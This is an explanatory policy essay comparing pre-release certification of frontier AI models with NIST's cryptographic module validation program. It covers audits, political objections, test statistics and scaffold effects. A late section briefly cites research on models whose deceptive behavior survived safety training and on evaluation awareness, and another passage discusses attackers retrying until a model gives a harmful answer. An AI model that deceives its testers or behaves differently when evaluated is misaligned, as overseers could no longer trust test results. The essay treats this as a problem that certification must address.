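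A buyer learns from such a certificate that the company has these procedures and that an outside auditor found them working in the part of the business it covers, but learns almost nothing about any particular model. The standard sets no required score on tests for dangerous abilities, and each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even though one would release a model that the other would consider far too dangerous.

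Auditors who hold a company to its own safety policy face a similar difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, an auditor can rarely find that it broke the promise.

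The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that there are no accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The lack of a standard therefore holds back developer audits as well as certification.

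### A well-run company can release an unsafe system

The main objection to auditing developers is that good practices do not guarantee a safe product. Suppose a company keeps honest records, guards its model weights well and has a diligent release committee. Its staff test whether a new model will help with biological weapons, using the best methods they know, and find no sign that it will. A week after release, a user finds a way to get that help. The auditors may have been right about everything they examined, but the model was still dangerous. Careful vendors can make flawed encryption modules too, and in the CMVP a laboratory tests each module, whatever the vendor's reputation.

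Supporters of auditing can reply that the audits they want include tests of AI systems. Even at AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, and under the paper's proposals a major release would lead to a new review. A company's practices also matter after a test has missed something, because a company that monitors its service and has a plan for incidents is more likely to notice the user's discovery and block it.

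This reply is convincing for the full audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, but it does not help a company whose only evidence is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Another drawback is that auditors at AAL-2 look at samples and assume the rest is similar, so a hospital choosing a particular version may find that nobody outside the company tested it. If auditors had to test every important release before customers could use it, the developer would face much the same delay as under certification.

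### What the CMVP leaves out

The CMVP has the opposite weakness, because it leaves buyers to judge the vendor. Its standard covers how a vendor tracks a module's versions and delivers it to buyers, but only for the module under test. Testing a correctly configured card could not have caught the error that weakened Taiwan's identity cards, but an inspection of factory procedures might have.

This omission is usually tolerable for cryptography. A good encryption module protects data even from someone who has its complete design, as long as the key stays secret, so copying the vendor's files does not by itself give a thief access to customers' data. A module that the vendor has built but not yet sold endangers nobody, because nobody is relying on it to protect their data.

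Neither point holds for a frontier AI model, because stolen weights work without the developer's safeguards and a model can do harm before its release. If an AI program examined only what a company submits for sale, as the CMVP does, the company alone would decide how to handle both dangers.

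## The case against compulsory certification now

Certification and auditing both need an examiner who can tell whether a developer has done enough. Some researchers who favor strict oversight of AI think no examiner can do this reliably yet, but they would accept certification once the tests were good enough. Company executives, free-market analysts and members of the Trump administration object instead to making companies wait for permission, and better tests would not resolve most of their objections.

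### A certificate that wrongly reassures

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023, so its doubts about testing carry weight. In October 2024, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, meaning "confident assurances" that a system is safe. AISI still wanted outsiders to test models, because they could check companies' claims, show developers where their safeguards failed, and warn governments of new dangers. In October 2026, AISI was still setting out how it would work with companies to develop technical best practice.

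A tester can show that a model is able to help design a weapon by getting it to do so, but three weeks of failed attempts don't show that it can't, because someone more skilled might succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. A certificate of safety needs an upper bound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, also finds that current assessments of what models can do and how they tend to behave are unreliable.

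Small changes to a test can also change its result. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which reformatting a harmful request, without changing its meaning, moved leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. The paper concludes that certification by benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, can pass unsafe systems. This follows if the test tries only one wording of each request, but less clearly if it tries hundreds. Human judges can also disagree. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that when three certified psychiatrists evaluated the safety of AI in mental health, their agreement scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 would be perfect. With agreement that low, whether a system passes could depend on which psychiatrist the laboratory hired.

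*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared existing benchmarks with the risks that EU regulators care about and found no established way to test whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company could report thousands of tests for bias and factual error and leave those categories unexamined, which the paper calls "a false sense of security". President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), began to fill one of these gaps by telling the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a benchmark for models' hacking abilities. But the benchmark is classified, so it cannot serve as a public standard the way FIPS 140-3 does.

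The false-assurance argument depends on the premise that buyers can learn little from a pass today about how a system will behave in use. An authority could check this by following models for a year after testing and counting how often the ones that passed caused the harm they were tested for. If passes predicted good behavior, and separate laboratories reached the same verdict on the same model, the premise would be wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests the more modest check of calculating whether a test was large enough to support the claim made from it. For example, by a standard statistical rule, 3,000 trials without a harmful answer support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000. The rule works only if the trials resemble what users will ask.

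The argument also assumes that a certificate would make people less careful than they are now, which is harder to defend. Every major AI laboratory already publishes safety evaluations before releasing a model, and according to the same paper, regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main evidence. The public is therefore already reassured by weak tests, often run by the company selling the product. A mistaken government certificate might do more damage because more people would trust it, but refusing to issue one does not make the companies' reports more reliable.

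### Weak tests written into law

A test can also get worse once companies have to pass it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) notes that benchmark scores become distorted when developers treat them as targets. If the law required a certain score for release, every developer would have a reason to train its models for that score. Keeping the test secret may help only partly. In the paper's simulation of the AI market, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper presents this result as a hypothesis to investigate in real markets.

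*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a system approved on a test that is no longer useful may carry quite different risks from those its score implies. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raises a similar concern about certifying the methods that AI auditors use. Best practice is still emerging, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that does not exist, and auditors would find it harder to update a certified method. The roadmap does not cover certifying AI products, so it supports the paper's warning only by analogy.

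This matters most if the law changes more slowly than tests become outdated. The CMVP's history suggests that it might, since FIPS 140-2 was 18 years old when its successor took effect. A regulator that could replace tests without a new act of Congress, and did so every few months, would largely remove the problem. The argument is therefore strong against a statute that names a particular benchmark, but weaker against one that lets a regulator choose the tests.

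### Who can afford to wait for approval

In May 2026, the White House was considering a review of new AI models like the one for medicines. Lyons (2026) called the idea a mistake in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while a language model's behavior depends on a nearly infinite range of inputs. The researchers hold a similar view, but Lyons would leave safety to companies and the courts, while AISI wants outside testers.

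Lyons argues on economic grounds that an established company such as OpenAI can absorb the cost of approval more easily than a startup. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023, which Lyons notes surprised economists less than other people. A license keeps competitors out, and because the remaining companies must all meet the same requirements, it pushes them to make similar products.

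Lyons's claim about startups holds only if the law applies to newcomers and the cost is large compared with what they already spend. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does not meet the first condition, because only very large developers would have to hire a verifier. The second is doubtful for frontier models, because the limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost little compared with training one. Spending several idle months waiting for approval could hurt a startup far more than the fee. Lyons would be wrong about startups if new developers kept entering the market at the same rate after certification became compulsory.

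Large companies' recent behavior gives Lyons some support. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examines the calls for regulation that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have made, and notes that some competitors, including the smaller developer Cohere, have pushed back. Incumbents trying to shut out rivals would behave this way, but so would companies that had seen the most dangerous models first.

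### Falling behind China

The best-known statement of the competition argument comes from a Senate hearing in May 2025. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, asked what would happen if the United States adopted a European system of prior approval. Altman answered that it "would be disastrous" and said he was nervous about "standards being set too early", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that approval requirements would slow innovation. He thought the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win the race with China, and that whoever got there first would be hard to displace.

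Cruz's evidence was that EU companies receive only 6% of the world's funding for AI startups. This is weak evidence about certification, because the EU's compulsory assessments for high-risk AI had not taken effect when Cruz spoke and still have not. Investors may have anticipated them, but Europe's funding gap could have many other causes.

Trump gave the same reason in May 2026 when he called off the signing of an order on model reviews about three hours before the ceremony. Lawfare reports that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, had phoned that morning to relay the industry's worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing. The order Trump signed in June lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. It also says that nothing in that section authorizes compulsory licensing. The rejected draft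 had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Delay helps a rival only if it is long and the rival does not face the same delay. China has its own approval process. According to the James Madison Institute, which opposes vetting in the United States, since 2023 China has required security assessments and registration for generative AI services offered to the public. Regulators there came to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its politics. The institute sees this as a warning of what American vetting could become, but the process also makes Chinese developers wait.

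The length of an American review is uncertain. AISI's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for standard tests and several weeks for the most thorough. An American company would probably lose few customers during a wait of a few weeks, but it could lose a whole generation of models if the wait were nearly a year, like the Intel module's in the CMVP. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in September Altman called the government's review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process". That review was voluntary, so his comment doesn't contradict what he told Cruz, but it suggests that a company can tolerate a short examination before release.

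### Approval as a political weapon

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, adds that officials who control releases will use that power against companies they dislike. Londoño works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and cites the restrictions the administration placed on Anthropic in June. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down. According to Londoño, the government relied on verbal evidence and published no standard for when the models would be safe enough to return.

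Londoño and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, agree with ARI that this is licensing under another name. The center adds that the arrangement operates in near-total secrecy and without authority from Congress. Even AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called the crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report summarized in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

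The episode is better evidence against secret decisions than against certification. Londoño still considers drug-style approval deeply flawed, but concedes that it would at least bring due process, some predictability and congressional oversight. An AI authority that worked from a published standard and gave its objections in writing, as the CMVP does, would have less room to punish a company for its politics. If it treated comparable models alike over several years, under governments of both parties, Londoño's fear would look exaggerated.

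### What the critics would do instead

Lyons would rely on lawsuits to hold companies responsible for the harm their models cause, and expects industry standards to develop from the cases. Lyons also trusts companies to restrain themselves, because Anthropic discovered Mythos's hacking abilities in its own tests and held the model back without a mandate. But one company's restraint is weak evidence about the others, and lawsuits do not solve the problem of permanent harm. Liability and prior control can also be combined. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that included both a legal duty of care and a power to block releases.

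The White House has asked Congress to rely on existing agencies and override state AI laws, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). One of the president's science and technology advisers, quoted by Tech Policy Press, expected Chinese and other models to gain advanced hacking abilities within six months. The adviser therefore preferred strengthening American computer systems to constraining American companies. The June order follows this approach by creating a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws. Certifying American models might stop attacks that use them, but it would not stop attacks that use foreign models.

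The order's other alternative is voluntary testing. Just Security objects that a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", and that the laboratories that cooperate today may not always want to.

Researchers lean more toward requiring companies to disclose what they know. Dave and colleagues point to aviation and clinical trials, where compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting produce more reliable information than private incentives would. Both industries use these measures alongside approval, however, since regulators also approve aircraft designs and new drugs before sale. The UK government has chosen to develop the AI auditing profession. Its roadmap promises a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors, with professional certification to come later. It also promises £11 million for new testing methods.

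In the United States, politics may keep certification voluntary regardless of the merits. Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any heavy-handed bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

### Narrower, voluntary and purchasing-based certificates

Supporters of certification reply that it can start small. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that developers already produce much of the evidence an assessor would need, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that the certifier could revise its thresholds as the science improves. AISI objected to certifying a system as safe. Like a CMVP certificate, an AI certificate could make a narrower claim, only that a named version withstood a listed set of attacks, which would be true even while the science is immature.

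Buyers might read more into a narrow certificate than it covers, as some do with encryption certificates. A narrow certificate also does not settle whether a model should be released, a decision the MONITOR Act would give to a regulator. Starting with narrow certificates therefore answers the researchers' objection to certificates better than their objection to compulsory approval.

Certification could also begin as a voluntary scheme, which *Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues would give buyers a usable signal while lawmakers catch up. It would produce the evidence that the researchers say is missing, because an authority could see whether certified systems behaved better. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, is already developing accreditation for the bodies that certify companies' AI management under ISO/IEC 42001. Demand may be growing too. The trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI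 Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now ask for evidence of outside checks and that insurers take them into account. But companies can decline, and a developer that expects to fail has little reason to apply. The UK roadmap also cites a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, which found that many firms stayed out because of the cost.

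Under a purchasing rule like the CMVP's, a startup would need a certificate only to sell to the government, and no American company would have to delay a release abroad. This greatly weakens the arguments about incumbents and China, though a startup might still find that private customers expect an AI certificate, as many came to expect the CMVP's.

The rule would not improve the tests, and an agency that relied on a weak test when buying an AI system would be misled as badly as any other customer.

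## How a security requirement becomes a test

A laboratory cannot test a goal as vague as "keep the keys safe", so the CMVP uses many narrower statements, each with its own checks. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 500 checks, some of which apply only to certain kinds of module.

### The boundary and the security policy

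The vendor of a hardware module draws the boundary around components such as circuit boards, processors, memory, connectors and the casing, along with the firmware inside them. The boundary of a firmware module contains the program files and the copy of the program running in memory.

*FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out NIST's changes to the international tests. Under these rules, the vendor of a hardware module must supply a diagram showing how the major components connect to each other and to outside equipment, with each connection labeled by the type of information it carries. The vendor must also identify the code that each processor runs and the memory that stores it.

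The diagram helps the laboratory find where a secret could leave the module. For example, a module must not send anything through its data output while it is erasing keys or in an error state. A tester can't check this properly without knowing where the outputs are, and might never test a connection that the vendor left off the diagram.

Testers, like buyers, rely on the module's public security policy. The tester follows the policy's instructions to put the module into its approved mode, in which it offers services that use algorithms NIST accepts. The laboratory can therefore find a mistake in those instructions before a customer follows them.

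### Areas, levels and assertions

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, provides the tests for ISO/IEC 19790, the standard that FIPS 140-3 adopts. The table gives an example from each of the 11 areas.

| Area | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Module specification | The vendor identifies the components inside the boundary |
| Interfaces | No data leaves through the data output during an error |
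| Roles, services and authentication | Nobody can read or replace stored passwords without permission |
| Software and firmware security | The module checks that its own code has not changed |
| Operational environment | At level 2, the operating system can block unauthorized reading of keys |
| Physical security | At levels 3 and 4, a hard casing stays hard at the extremes of its temperature range |
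| Non-invasive security | The module resists attacks that work out a key from, for example, its power consumption |
| Management of keys and other sensitive values | The module can erase its unprotected keys |
| Self-tests | The module enters an error state if it fails a test of itself |
| Life-cycle assurance | The vendor lists known vulnerabilities and explains how it dealt with any that affect security |
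| Mitigation of other attacks | The vendor documents any further protection that it claims |

The four security levels add requirements within these areas. From level 2 upward, for example, a module must hide a password from onlookers as someone types it, and at level 4 the operator must prove their identity in more than one way. The levels differ greatly in physical security. Celi and colleagues list eight physical security tests that apply at every level and require the tester to handle or run the module, and another 47 that apply only at higher levels. A module gets a level for each area, and its overall level is the lowest of these.

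The testing standard states each requirement as an assertion, quoted directly from ISO/IEC 19790. NIST defines an assertion as a statement that must be true for the module to satisfy an area at a given level. The standard then lists the information the vendor must supply, called vendor evidence, and the instructions for the tester, called test evidence. NIST and the Canadian centre can change the evidence and the tests.

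### One requirement from start to finish

Assertion AS09.28, which applies at all four levels, requires a module to provide methods of erasing all the unprotected keys and other sensitive security values inside it. An agency that throws away an encrypted drive, for example, needs to be sure that nobody can take the keys from it. The standard calls this erasure "zeroisation", and a module can do it by overwriting a key with zeros, ones or random data.

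According to Schaffer, the vendor must document the erasing technique and any restrictions on when it works. The vendor must also say which unprotected values the module erases and which it doesn't, and justify leaving any behind. The vendor has to explain why erasing is fast enough to prevent an attacker from getting the keys partway through, and how the method keeps keys out of an attacker's reach. If an operator has to do the erasing by hand, the security policy must give the procedure.

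The laboratory then has six checks to make:

1. Confirm that the documentation is complete and that the vendor's reasons are accurate.
2. Find out which keys and other values are in the module, give the command to erase them, and try to use each unprotected one.
3. Give the command and verify that the module erases the values quickly enough.
4. Verify that any value left behind is either encrypted with an approved algorithm or protected inside another validated module.
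5. For erasure by hand, verify that the documentation keeps the procedure under the operator's control.
6. If the operator does not directly control the procedure, check the vendor's explanation of why an attacker still could not get the keys.

Suppose an encrypted drive holds two unprotected keys. The tester encrypts a file with each key, gives the erase command, and tries to decrypt both files. If either file still opens, the drive fails.

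Some checks require more judgment. Schaffer does not specify how many seconds is fast enough, so the tester must assess the vendor's reasoning. The rules help by putting the burden of proof on the vendor. If anything is uncertain or ambiguous, the tester must ask for more information.

The tester also can't just write "yes" beside each check, because a yes/no answer "does not provide sufficient assurance". For a test on the running module, the report must describe the method and tools and summarize the results. Government reviewers can then see how the laboratory reached its conclusion, even though they didn't watch the test.

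### Reading documents, reading code and running the module

Celi and colleagues sort the program's checks into three main kinds, though some checks combine them. The first is reading the vendor's documents, as in checks 1, 5 and 6 of the erasure example. Many document checks establish only that the right information is present, and the laboratory uses other tests to find out whether it is accurate. According to NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, the laboratory checks documents other than the security policy, such as design papers, and the government needs only an assurance that it has done so.

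Reading source code can reveal whether the module does what the documents claim. For example, when a component is supposed to verify the format of incoming data, the tester examines the code to confirm that it does.

Checks 2, 3 and 4 involve running the module. So does the test of who may enter a key. The tester enters the key in an authorized role, then tries again in an unauthorized one, and the module must reject the second attempt. Physical tests also belong in this group, such as trying to peel off a tamper-evident sticker without leaving a mark.

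A laboratory can't replace the module with a software imitation for these operational tests. In a draft guide from April 2026, Celi and colleagues explain that a laboratory may use an imitation to force some errors, but only if it can justify why it can't produce them in the real module. It may also modify the module to cause an error, as long as it doesn't change the code or circuitry that produces the response under test.

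### Testing an algorithm against known answers

An encryption algorithm is easier to test than most of a module, because each input has one correct output. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used method of encrypting data, combines a key with a 16-byte block of data to produce a 16-byte encrypted block. NIST's AES standard includes this example, in which each pair of characters represents one byte:

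| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Key | 00 01 02 03 04 05 06 07 08 09 0a 0b 0c 0d 0e 0f |
| Data | 00 11 22 33 44 55 66 77 88 99 aa bb cc dd ee ff |
| Correct output | 69 c4 e0 d8 6a 7b 04 30 d8 cd b7 80 70 b4 c5 5a |

If an implementation gets one character of the output wrong, it is not implementing AES correctly.

A dishonest vendor could store the answers to published examples, so laboratories also test with new examples. The laboratory tells a NIST server which algorithms and key lengths the implementation supports. The server generates inputs and sends them without the answers. The laboratory runs the inputs through the implementation and returns the outputs, which the server compares with the correct answers.

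This testing belongs to a separate scheme, the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program. A vendor must pass the tests before the CMVP will validate the module, according to *Cryptographic Testing*, the laboratory atsec's description of its services. The laboratory preferably sends the inputs through the module's normal connections. If those connections do not reach the part that does the encryption, the vendor can modify the module under the laboratory's supervision, or the laboratory can use a simulator.

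Modules also store known answers. While in use, a module runs a sample calculation for an algorithm and compares the result with the stored answer, without help from an operator. If the two differ, the module enters an error state. This can catch a fault that develops after the module leaves the laboratory.

### Why a few thousand inputs can be enough

AES with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years, so NIST's tests cover only a tiny fraction of them. In one, the Monte Carlo test, the implementation encrypts 1,000 times in a row, using each result as the next input, and does this 100 times with a new key each time. An error anywhere in the chain will almost certainly change the final results, but the test still covers only 100,000 encryptions.

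Such a small sample is useful because an ordinary AES program applies the same few operations to every key. With a 128-bit key, AES processes a block in ten rounds. In each round, it looks up each of the block's 16 bytes in a fixed 256-entry table and replaces it, then rearranges the bytes and combines them with material from the key. Encrypting one block therefore takes 160 table lookups.

Suppose a programmer has mistyped one entry in that table. If the lookups are effectively random, the chance that one encryption never uses the wrong entry is (255/256)^160, or about 53%. The chance that ten encryptions all miss it is about 0.2%, and for 100 encryptions it is less than one in 10^27. A laboratory would find this error very quickly, even though it had tried almost none of the possible keys.

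The calculation depends on a complete specification. The AES standard fixes the correct output for every key and block, so anyone can check the result of a new test by working out the right answer, without judging whether the output is good enough.

It also depends on the error being an ordinary mistake. A malicious programmer could add an instruction to reveal the data whenever one particular key appears. Random tests would almost certainly miss that key, but someone reading the source code could notice the instruction. However, each of the standard's source-code checks concerns a particular requirement, so they don't guarantee that a tester reads every line looking for sabotage.

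The argument is weaker for some other algorithms. Public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secrets without first sharing a key, often involves arithmetic on numbers hundreds of digits long. Software splits these numbers into pieces, and a mistake in carrying a digit from one piece to the next may affect only a tiny fraction of calculations. A few thousand random inputs could easily miss the mistake, so testers have to choose numbers likely to trigger it or examine the arithmetic itself.

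### Testing whether a key is unpredictable

A correct algorithm gives little protection if an attacker can guess the key. Modules make keys from a noise source, a physical process that is hard to predict, such as tiny variations in a circuit's timing. A laboratory can't test the noise by comparing it with a known answer, because predictable noise would be useless for making keys.

The laboratory estimates the noise source's entropy, a measure of how hard its output is to guess. NIST uses a cautious version called min-entropy, which depends on the attacker's best guess. If the most likely value has probability p, the min-entropy is −log2(p) bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. A source that produces a 1 60% of the time has about 0.74 bits per output, so a vendor would need at least 348 independent outputs to collect 256 bits of entropy.

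The difficult part is showing that the outputs are independent. If each output partly depends on the one before, 348 of them may contain much less entropy than calculated. NIST's entropy standard, SP 800-90B, therefore requires at least a million consecutive samples, and another thousand from each of a thousand restarts. Statistical tests check these samples for bias and patterns.

Even a million samples can't show that a noise source is unpredictable. The digits of pi pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, but anyone can calculate them. The vendor must therefore also explain what physical process produces the noise and why an attacker could not predict it. The program credits the source with no more entropy than the vendor's estimate or the estimate from the samples, whichever is lower.

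NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a running list of changes to its guidance, shows what such an explanation can involve. Some modules combine the output of several ring oscillators, small circuits that switch back and forth with slightly irregular timing. If two of them synchronized, combining them could add little or no entropy, even if each looked random on its own. Reviewers had always required vendors to justify this kind of combination, and in April 2026 NIST added that requirement to its written guidance.

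A noise source may also behave differently when it is hot or when its power supply changes. NIST strongly recommends evaluating physical noise sources under several operating conditions, and will require this after 31 December 2026. When the noise comes from a computer's ordinary components, replacing a hard disk with a solid-state drive can affect the entropy, so NIST doesn't let vendors assume that results from one hardware model hold for another.

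Testing a noise source leaves much more room for dispute than testing AES. In February 2026, for example, Geomys, which makes the cryptographic module for the programming language Go, received NIST's comments on a noise source it had submitted. The laboratory had apparently not asked for data that might be needed to justify the over-sampling rate, which determines how many extra measurements the source collects to ensure enough entropy. Geomys could find no public description of the test procedures and had relied on the laboratory's advice.

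After further exchanges, NIST approved the source. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 March update* (2026) reports that the certificate covers 384-bit outputs with "full entropy", meaning each bit is practically as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. The program can therefore certify a statistical property, but the applicant has to defend an explanation of where the randomness comes from. Part of the method may be less public than FIPS 140-3.

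### What conformance leaves out

A module can pass every check and still be part of an insecure product. According to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026), certificate 5247 covers version 1.0.0 of the Go module, which comes with Go 1.24 and later. A programmer could use that module to encrypt a hospital's patient records and then leave the password in a public file. The records would be exposed, but the certificate would still be accurate because the mistake is outside the module's boundary.

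An agency that sells a drive without giving the erase command likewise gets no benefit from the laboratory's test.

The checks do not cover some attacks. A device's power consumption, for example, can reveal information about a key even when the device is calculating correctly. ISO/IEC 19790 has a section on these non-invasive attacks, but Celi and colleagues mark its requirements as ones the CMVP does not yet enforce. A buyer worried about such attacks therefore needs other evidence that a device resists them.

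A certificate also does not show that the standard itself is sound. A known-answer test establishes that a module performs the calculation in the standard, so if someone discovers how to break an approved algorithm, every correct implementation becomes vulnerable. The program may also allow methods that its own experts advise against. In August 2026, NIST updated its rules for one "combination method" of sending keys securely. It strongly recommended against the method because of security concerns but did not forbid it.

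## Whether an AI system can be tested against a standard

To certify an AI system before release, a laboratory would have to compare it with a written standard and reach a verdict that a second laboratory would share. CMVP laboratories can do this for AES because the standard fixes the correct output for every input, testers can read the program, and the program applies the same few operations to every input. Testers have none of these advantages with a learned system, which is an AI system whose behavior comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

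### What testers of AI have to do without

No document gives the correct response to everything a person might ask an AI system. Two people may ask a chatbot in the same words how many painkillers are dangerous. A parent whose child has opened the bottle needs a quick, exact answer, while someone thinking of suicide needs a different one. Developers publish principles for their models, but a tester can't calculate the right reply from a principle. The psychiatrists in *Measurement Without Validity* also agreed very little about which systems were safe.

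Some tasks are easier to check. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and a tester can run a program that a model wrote to see whether it works. It is therefore easier for laboratories to measure what a system can do than whether it behaves well.

An AI system has source code, but reading it reveals little about how the system will behave. The code mostly specifies how to multiply and add the model's weights. Depending on those weights, the same code could tutor students or write malware on request. Researchers can partly interpret the calculations inside a model, but according to NIST, it is still an open question how and when such evidence is more reliable than a system's outputs.

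Sabotage is harder to find in an AI model than in an AES program, because nobody can search billions of weights for a hidden instruction the way a tester can search the program. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work on models whose deceptive behavior persisted through safety training.

Testing a sample of inputs is also less reliable for a chatbot than for an encryption algorithm. AES with a 128-bit key has about 10^77 combinations of key and data block, but a few thousand of them are enough to find an ordinary mistake, because one wrong table entry gives the wrong result in almost half of all encryptions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different sequences of 20 words, and a chatbot's mistakes may affect only a few kinds of input. It may handle a thousand short questions about chemistry safely and then fail on a long document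 about the same subject.

A small sample would still be informative if it resembled real use, as a pollster's sample resembles the voters. But before release, nobody has a record of how people use the system, and they change their habits once they learn what it can do.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose a laboratory sends a system 3,000 requests and gets no harmful answer. If each request independently has a probability p of producing one, the chance of getting none in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, the bound is approximately 3/n. For 3,000 requests it is 0.1%, so a system that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 on average would still get through the whole test about one time in 20.

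A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a popular system may receive a million requests a day.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000 a day. A regulator might accept that if the failures are rude replies. If each failure gives somebody usable help with a weapon, a regulator would want a bound closer to one a year, which would take about 1.1 billion clean trials.

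The trials must also be independent. A laboratory could reach 3,000 by writing 30 scenarios and rewording each one 100 times. If the system's failures depend on the scenario and not on the wording, the laboratory has in effect run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. Better statistics can help describe this kind of uncertainty. NIST has published a method that in many cases measures the uncertainty in scores more precisely than current techniques, and illustrated it with 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. But NIST notes that some published benchmark results have no error bars.

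No statistical method can correct for a test that leaves out part of real use. Suppose 2% of real conversations last for hours, and the system gives a harmful answer in 10% of those but never in short ones. A test made up of short conversations would find nothing, even if the laboratory ran another million of them. In use, the failure rate would be 0.2%, twice the supposed upper bound, or 2,000 failures a day.

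The bound also assumes that users come across failures by accident, but someone who wants a harmful answer will keep trying. If each independent attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a person who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and software can make the attempts automatically. That person can then publish the wording that worked for others to copy. AES withstands this sort of search because it has far too many keys for an attacker to try, but an AI system that fails once in 1,000 requests has no comparable protection.

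### Scores that depend on how the test is run

Before testing a model, a laboratory has to make several choices that can each change the score: how to word the questions, how long answers can be, how to grade them, and which scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) to use.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) examines evaluation settings by changing one at a time while keeping the model and data the same. A limit on output length can stop a model before it reaches its answer, so it appears unable to solve a problem it was solving. Two programs that extract the final answer can produce different scores from identical text. The paper concludes that a benchmark result should state these settings, the exact version of the model, and the uncertainty in the score. A standard could easily require that, and CMVP laboratories already have to describe their methods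 and tools.

Recording the settings does not show which ones are right, though. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Changing the scaffold affected some models differently from others, and the effect could reverse between easier and harder questions. The study concludes that scores from a single scaffold are "not model properties". A standard that prescribed one scaffold would make the test uniform but could favor the models that happened to work well with that scaffold.

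Better models may not remove the problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) separated the variation in scores caused by task difficulty from the variation caused by prompt wording. It found that frontier models were sensitive to wording in much the same way as smaller models with public weights.

Measurements of safety have similar weaknesses. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six frontier chat models from six providers. Three of its four main safety benchmarks used multiple-choice questions. Results got worse under one scaffold, but according to the study, the multiple-choice format may explain part of the decline. A laboratory that failed a system on such evidence might have found a real danger, or only that the scaffold worked badly with the question format.

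A laboratory can also measure less ability than a skilled user could get out of the same model. Testers try to close this gap through elicitation, adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators who do this badly can seriously misjudge a model. It advises them to use 70% to 80% of the questions for adjusting the setup and to keep the rest unseen for the final score, because otherwise they may only find settings that suit those particular questions.

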